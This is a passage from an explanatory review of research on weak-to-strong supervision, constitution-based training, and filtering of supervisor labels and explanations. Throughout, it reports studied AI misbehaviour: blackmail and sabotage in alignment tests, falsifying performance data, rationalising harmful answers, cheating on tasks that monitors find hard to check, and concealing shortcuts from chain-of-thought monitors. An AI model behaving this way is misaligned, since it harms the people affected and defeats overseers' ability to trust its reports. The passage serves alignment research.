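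Two of the published examples show how the transcripts differed. In one, written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. The AI dwells on the accidents the rival might cause, then rejects sabotage in a sentence about its integrity. In the other, written with the instruction, an AI could falsify performance data to survive an unfair comparison. It explains that this would be deception, says the comparison is flawed, and decides to object through proper channels.

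The drop from 15% to 3% measures the effect of better explanations, and perhaps of somewhat different conduct, since the instruction also recommended openness and deference to people. It doesn't measure the effect of adding explanations to bare demonstrations, because both responses contain reasons. The number of transcripts doesn't account for the result, because Kutasov and colleagues found much the same when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set.

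Training on conversations that looked nothing like the tests gave an even better result. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automated system more authority.

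Claude Sonnet 4 produced this dataset itself, in four main steps:

1. It wrote a dilemma to fit a principle from Anthropic's constitution.
2. It revised the dilemma to improve its quality.
3. It answered, following an instruction to act in line with the constitution.
4. It reread the conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment |
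|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct with better reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas, without step 2 | 2% |
| Advice on dilemmas, without step 4 | 19% |

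Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the tests. Its effects also carried over better to other situations. On an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment assessment, the model trained on advice scored best overall on avoiding misaligned behaviour, while training on scenarios similar to the tests had not improved results. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

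### What a weak supervisor could contribute

In Anthropic's experiment, the same model wrote the explanations and learned from them, so there was no weak supervisor. The people who wrote the constitution supplied the principles, and Sonnet 4 worked out what those principles implied for each dilemma.

Without the final rewriting step, the advice removed only 3 of the 22 percentage points of misalignment. The unrevised answers came from a capable model that had been told to follow the constitution. If its explanations helped so little, a less capable writer's might not help at all. Nobody has tested this by having a much smaller model do the rewriting and training the larger one on the result.

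The preference model, which scores responses in Anthropic's ordinary training, is the closest thing in the study to a weak supervisor. When the researchers used its scores to choose transcripts of good conduct, misalignment fell less than it had with their other filter. They attribute this to the preference model, which, like Claude itself, was poor at recognizing good conduct in these situations.

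The rewriting step also has a more hopeful interpretation. Sonnet 4 improved its own answers by comparing them with a written standard, so the improvement didn't require a more capable writer. A weak supervisor might then need to supply only the standard and could let the student write the explanations, much as a weak critic can point out a problem and let the student fix it.

This division of labour relies heavily on the student interpreting the principles correctly. Suppose the manager's student takes "send customer records" to mean emailing them. It will write clear, well-argued explanations of why a program that copies records to an outside server is acceptable, and then train on them. The manager can read those explanations, though not the code, but to spot the mistake she would need to know that copying to a server is a way of sending.

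The student may also learn the principles without adopting them. After training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's models described Claude's beliefs differently depending on whether they were asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. The difference remained when the training included good demonstrations, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it.

### A few demonstrations that contradict the reasons

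A supervisor who states a sound principle can still give examples that break it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well principles hold up against such examples. Their models assigned ships to a fictional trade route. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

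The test used cases where the two motives led to different choices. As in the cheese experiment, the models' choices depended on the documents. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and maximised profit 92% of the time after the profit documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The share of charter-following choices fell from 90% to 13% in one model, and the share of profit-maximising choices fell from 92% to 46% in the other. The documents contained 190 million tokens.

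The 2% figure makes the models seem more easily swayed than they were. The other 98% of demonstrations were consistent with both motives, so all the demonstrations that distinguished between the motives contradicted the documents. If a student model assigns each demonstration a 5% chance of breaking the true rule, it should treat each contradiction as 19-to-1 evidence against the documents. There were 164 contradictions, and ten independent ones would outweigh prior odds of a trillion to one in favor of the documents.

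Unfortunately, a weak supervisor's mistakes are likely to follow the same pattern as the manager's. Her few approvals of programs that leak private data could outweigh even a perfect explanation of why privacy matters.

Each model also followed its documents less than before when the demonstrations were mixed, with 10% favouring the charter, 10% favouring profit and the rest fitting both. An ideal reasoner would have treated the two opposing sets as roughly cancelling out and kept following its documents.

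With 2% contrary demonstrations, the charter-trained model became quicker to abandon the charter as following it got more expensive. Talking to the student wouldn't reveal this problem, because its answers showed as much knowledge of the clauses as they did without the contrary demonstrations, and favored following rules over making a profit about as often.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that no demonstration covers, which is where a weak supervisor most needs help. They demonstrated five of the charter's clauses and covered the other two only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the undemonstrated clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. The figures for Gemma-3-27B were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller still when the researchers replaced examples of dispatchers following those two clauses with general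 descriptions of the same length. This suggests that part of the improvement came from examples in the documents rather than from the principles.

### Whether principles survive further training

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it how to behave, often with rewards unrelated to conduct. The evidence is mixed on whether principles last through this later training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports one of the discouraging results. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behave well and explain why they rejected the alternative. They trained another copy on similar texts about AI systems that behave badly. Both copies then went through reasoning training on mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions close to the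 texts, the copy trained on good behaviour scored higher, as expected. On realistic chats and agent tasks, the two copies showed no consistent difference, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad behaviour did better.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that their value documents lost their advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

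Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI systems. They report that such improvements persisted through reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it worked in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's experiment deliberately left safety training out. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, especially since Li and colleagues also found that documents did much less on their own than with demonstrations. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes Google's version of the method for Gemini 3 Flash, in which fine-tuning on chats that demonstrated the traits was effective even in unfamiliar situations.

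Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Khursheed and colleagues tested a similar situation by teaching gpt-oss-20b a constitution, then rewarding it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models taught a constitution had reached 60% by then, and nearly matched the original after 120 steps. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule itself didn't cause the delay.

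The constitution did affect how the models justified their harmful answers. Before giving a harmful answer, the models with a constitution argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply. One reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same training, argued this way only 34% of the time and often gave no justification at all. The models that had learned value-based reasons made this argument about as often as the other models with a constitution.

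This looks like the policy misuse that explanations nearly eliminated in Li and colleagues' experiment. But their training never rewarded breaking the rules. A weak supervisor unknowingly rewards it whenever she approves a program that leaks. Her student could learn the privacy principle well and use it to argue that each leak is an exception.

Some of the training lasted, and the principles held up better in areas where the later rewards didn't contradict them. After training that rewarded harmful answers, the models with a constitution lied barely more often than before, whereas the original model lied more. After a separate round of training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model on short text tasks.

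### Training on the reasoning itself

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and people and automated monitors read it for signs of trouble. This is particularly useful to a weak supervisor. The manager would recognise a sentence about copying customer records in the student's reasoning, even if she did not recognise the leak in its code. If her explanations become training targets for that reasoning, the student learns to write what she would write, and she learns less from it about how the student reached its decision.

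Training on a model's reasoning can make the model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training signal, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

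If shortcuts became 26% more common, as those features suggest, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, so anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that it was becoming more honest. But the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

The Google incident doesn't show that imitating explanations makes a model hide things. Under Google's penalty, mentioning a shortcut lowered the model's reward, so the model could raise its reward by leaving the mention out. Imitation has no such penalty, and a supervisor's explanations could even include examples of admitting to a shortcut.

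Imitation can still weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. The manager might supply reasoning that always includes "I checked that no customer records leave the system". Training would then reward the student for writing that sentence whether or not it had checked. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. A model with more control is better able to leave something out of its reasoning, though the researchers call such control an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor.

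A model can be taught principles without training its reasoning directly. Kutasov and colleagues switched off Claude's extended thinking in their demonstrations and advice data, so the reasons were part of the reply to the user. Li and colleagues put the reasons in documents and got good results with demonstrations that contained no written reasoning. But leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks but applied no reward to the reasoning. On one of the two coding benchmarks, monitors then caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with a constitution than by the original model. The models with a constitution seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

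## Choosing which explanations to train on

A weak supervisor's output is usually a mix of good and bad, and students often do better when trained on only part of it. Yang and colleagues kept only the solutions whose answers matched the student's own, and Yuan and colleagues got their best results from correct solutions alone. Selecting correct solutions requires an answer key, and so did the filter that Jin and colleagues applied to critiques. Without a key, a developer has to look for indirect signs that a label or an explanation is sound, the simplest being agreement with another source.

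### What an agreement filter keeps

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe and gets 300 of them wrong. The student labels the same programs without seeing her labels and also gets 300 wrong, 150 of which she got wrong too. The developer keeps only the programs on which their labels match.

| | Programs | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 550 | Yes |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 150 | No |
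| Only the student wrong | 150 | No |
| Both wrong | 150 | Yes |

Because there are only two possible verdicts, the supervisor and student always agree when both are wrong. The filter therefore keeps every error they share and removes the supervisor's other errors. It keeps 700 programs, 150 of them with wrong labels, so the error rate falls from 30% to 150/700, or 21%. If the supervisor and student made their errors independently, both would be wrong on only 90 programs and right on 490, and the rate would fall to about 16%. If they made exactly the same errors, the filter would remove nothing.

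Even with a better student, the filtered labels can be less accurate than the student's own verdicts. Suppose the student's only errors are the 150 it shares with its supervisor. The filter then keeps 850 programs, and 18% of their labels are wrong, compared with 15% of the student's verdicts on all 1,000. The filter has discarded the 150 programs on which the student could have corrected its supervisor.

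The student already gives every label that passes, so these labels can make it more confident but can't correct it. The explanations attached to them can still add a new reason, which may be better or worse than the student's own. The errors that pass are also more likely to follow a pattern. A random mistake by the supervisor will match a student's error only by chance, whereas both may approve a leaking program because it looks right.

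### How often models make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The same formula applies to the programs, where both error rates are 0.3 and a correlation of about 0.29 gives the 15% of shared errors. That correlation is realistic, since the researchers measured a correlation of 0.25 between the answers of pairs of 15 open models, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

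Using models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal states, that share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another way of reading the internal states, the share rose slightly. How accurate each model was mattered more than whether the two were related.

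Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions, where two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

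Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They showed each model a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. Counting these cases showed that at least 11% of jointly accepted claims were false. The method can't detect a consistent misconception, however, because a manager who believes that a leaking program is safe will also deny that it is unsafe.

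Agreement is much better evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. The weaker teacher in *SwS* answered 500 competition mathematics problems several times each, and the researchers tested how well successive filters worked:

| Answers kept | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's most common answer to every problem | 500 | 85.4% |
| Only those that made up more than half of the teacher's attempts | 444 | 94.4% |
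| Only those the student also gave in at least a quarter of its attempts | 407 | 97.5% |

The last filter removed 37 problems, about 15 with wrong answers and 22 with right ones. The problems came from the MATH test set, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B can partly reproduce from memory. The teacher was the instruction-tuned version of that model, so the filters may work less well on problems that are new to both models.

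### Reading the supervisor's internal states

*Trust Functions* uses a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. These can indicate that an answer is wrong even when the text is worded confidently.

1. The supervisor answers questions that have known answers.
2. The researchers record its final-layer hidden state at the last token of each response, and train a small network to predict from this whether the answer is right.
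3. The supervisor answers new questions, and the network gives each answer a trust score.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The supervisors were OLMo2-1B, which scored 43.1%, and Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 52.6%. The trained students all used the same number of examples.

| Labels used to train the student | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
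|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of the supervisor's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels the supervisor was most confident in | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Labels on which two weak supervisors agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Trusted labels worked about as well as correct ones. Nearly all of the OLMo student's gain came from choosing labels well, whereas the Qwen student got most of its gain even when labels were chosen at random. For Qwen, choosing labels on which two weak supervisors agreed worked worse than choosing at random.

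The paper measures recovery relative to the untrained student's performance. By this measure, random labels recovered only 12% of the possible gain for the OLMo student, while the usual measure, performance gap recovered, would be 83%.

In chess, Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on trusted moves, but 39.9% after training on the same number of correct moves. The benefit came mostly from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles and replaced the few wrong moves with correct ones, the student still scored 43.6%. The network favoured easier puzzles, but training on a random selection of equally easy ones didn't help the larger students, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the benefit.

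The method needs correct answers to questions in the same format as the new ones, because the scores become less reliable when the format changes. It also needs a supervisor whose internal states show which of its answers are wrong. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, about 31% of the labels the method selected from a 1.7B supervisor were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that reading internal states lowered false agreement between models from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the verdicts read this way were more accurate. The errors in those verdicts were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. The method can't be used with a human supervisor, who has no hidden states to read.

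### Giving confident labels more weight

A supervisor's confidence is easier to obtain. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model to score chatbot responses, then had it choose the better response in each new pair. They multiplied each pair's training loss by

weight = 2σ(s₁ − s₂) − 1

where s₁ is the score of the chosen response, s₂ is the score of the other, and σ, as in DPO, gives a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. Unlike a filter, this needs no cutoff, and the best cutoff varied between datasets.

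With a 0.5B supervisor and a 7B student, weighting scored 75.2% on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, compared with 71.3% for training on only the most confident 30% of pairs and 71.1% for training on human labels. The score is how often a separate reward model rated the student's response above the one the same model gave before preference training.

Scoring above human labels on this measure is poor evidence that any labels are better than human ones. An earlier method also scored slightly above human labels, at 72.0%, although its supervisor agreed with people on only 52.6% of pairs, which is close to chance. The benefit of weighting shrank with larger students, and with a 14B student the weighted labels scored slightly below those of the earlier method. Each result comes from a single run, and in these experiments the supervisor had first trained on human labels for 30%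 of the data.

Confidence can show which judgements were close to random, but not whether the reviewer is biased. The reviewer who prefers longer answers will be surest when one answer is far longer than the other, so weighting her labels by confidence would give the most influence to the pairs that show her bias most clearly.

### Using the student's own answer

An agreement filter discards a question when the student disagrees with its supervisor, even if the student is right. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) kept the question and changed the label. They had a 14B student answer science questions with known answers, and trained a classifier to predict which ones the student would get right. On new questions, they used the student's answer as the label when the classifier gave it more than an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise, they used the supervisor's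 label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on a 1.8B supervisor's labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Selective method without the classifier | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| Full selective method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The classifier's usefulness depends on how well it works on unfamiliar tasks. One test is how often it gives a higher score to a question the student gets right than to one the student gets wrong, where guessing would achieve 50%. After training on one set of science questions, the classifier scored 89% on another, SciQ, 80% on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, and 48% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Lang and colleagues report some generalisation across tasks and difficulties, but the classifier did no better than guessing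 on mathematics. Using it there would mean choosing which of the supervisor's labels to replace more or less at random.

Replacing the supervisor's label also means replacing her explanation. If she called a program safe and the student judges that it leaks, her reason for calling it safe no longer fits the label, and the student would have to write a new explanation. This may not make training worse, since in Yang and colleagues' experiments students learned more from their own solutions than from the supervisor's.

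### Right answers with wrong reasons

All the methods so far select labels or final answers, but a right answer can be reached for a wrong reason. When the manager approves a sound program because "everything displays correctly", the student agrees and the verdict is correct, so a filter on answers keeps her explanation, even if it checks them against a perfect answer key.

Suppose a fifth of the supervisor's correct verdicts in the earlier example come with bad reasons. Then, of the 700 programs that pass the agreement filter, 150 have wrong verdicts and another 110 have right verdicts with bad reasons. So 37% of the explanations are bad, although only 21% of the labels are wrong. The gap can be about as large in real data. About 12% of the answers that Yang and colleagues kept were wrong, but GPT-4o found a faulty step in 27% of the weak supervisor's solutions that passed the same kind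 of check. If both figures describe the same solutions, at least 15% combined a right answer with faulty reasoning.

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, trained a student model using both correct and incorrect rationales. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote a rationale leading to the correct answer and a similar one leading to a wrong answer. In one task, the student learned to write the correct rationale, state that it was correct, and then answer. In the other, it read the wrong rationale, marked as wrong, and learned to write the correct one. The wrong rationale was never a training target, so the student was not trained to repeat its mistake.

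They also gave more weight to some rationales than to others. The weight falls as this quantity rises:

Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|

where Lᵣ is the student's loss on the rationale and Lₐ is its loss on the answer. The expression equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example counts for little if the student finds either part hard to predict.

Across five benchmarks, Llama2-7B averaged 44.3% after ordinary training on rationales, 51.8% with the correction task, 49.4% with the weighting, and 52.9% with both. But the teacher was generally stronger than the student, and the researchers used correct answers to decide which rationales were wrong. They added the weighting because a rationale with a right answer can still contain flaws.

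With a weak supervisor, the weighting could favor bad reasons. A student soon learns to predict a reason that appears in every example, so "because it is longer" would have a very low loss. As long as the student could also predict the reviewer's verdict, her worst reason would get a high weight. The correction task looks more promising for weak supervision because it uses mistakes, and a weak supervisor makes many of them. It still requires a way to identify the mistaken rationales and a better rationale to replace each one.

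### Selecting judgements of single steps

A developer can judge each step of an explanation instead of accepting or rejecting the whole. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) did this in *DC-W2S* for biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene in a liver cell line changes the activity of another. They warn that a model that invents a plausible mechanism and guesses the right answer may be more dangerous than one that is obviously wrong, because the invented mechanism could lead researchers to run the wrong experiment.

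A 4B model wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, and two kinds of automated judge assessed each step in them. Qwen3-32B judged whether the step was correct, using three different prompts. Smaller models tried to finish the reasoning from that point, and the step counted as good if at least half of their attempts reached the correct final answer. A majority vote decided the step's label.

The researchers rated each label's reliability in two ways. Self-consensus is one minus the variance of the judges' votes, so a vote of five to one scores 0.86 and an even split scores 0.75. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. They used these ratings to choose training data for a process reward model, which scores reasoning step by step. They then used this model to pick the best of eight attempts at each question.

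A reward model trained on 100,000 selected chains achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 64.5% on a cell line absent from its training data. Training on all 351,000 chains gave 64.0%. In another test, the researchers kept every chain but trained only on the steps that rated highly on both measures, which were about 62% of the step labels. The score was still close to 64%. Some other steps divided the judges but resembled steps they agreed on. Training on these alone was of little use, but adding them to the reliable steps sometimes helped.

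Developers can discard many doubtful step judgements with little loss. But both ratings measure agreement, not truth, so a misconception that all the judges share would score well on both. The researchers had no expert labels for the steps and tested the reward model by whether it picked correct final answers. The judges also weren't weak, since all of them relied on the correct final answer and one was eight times the size of the student.

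A weak supervisor would have to check steps without that help. She needs to judge whether each step is true and follows from the ones before it, so she must be able to understand the hardest step, though she needn't be able to find it herself. Suppose she checks 1,000 ten-step solutions, of which 700 are sound and 300 contain one faulty step. She judges each step correctly 95% of the time and rejects a solution if she thinks any step is faulty. If her errors are independent, she accepts only about 60% of the sound solutions (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but she also accepts only about 9 of the faulty ones, so about 2% of the solutions she keeps are faulty.

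Now suppose half of the faulty steps state something she wrongly believes, so she always approves them. She then accepts about 99 faulty solutions, which make up 19% of the solutions she keeps. Checking steps therefore works well against slips but poorly against her own misconceptions.

The manager could judge a step without understanding it by having other models finish the reasoning from there and checking whether they reach the correct answer, but she would need to know that answer. If she used her own answer and it was wrong, a sound step that led away from it would count as a bad one. Checking each step also doesn't reveal missing steps. She could correctly approve every sentence in an explanation of why a program is safe without noticing that it leaves out where the customer records go.
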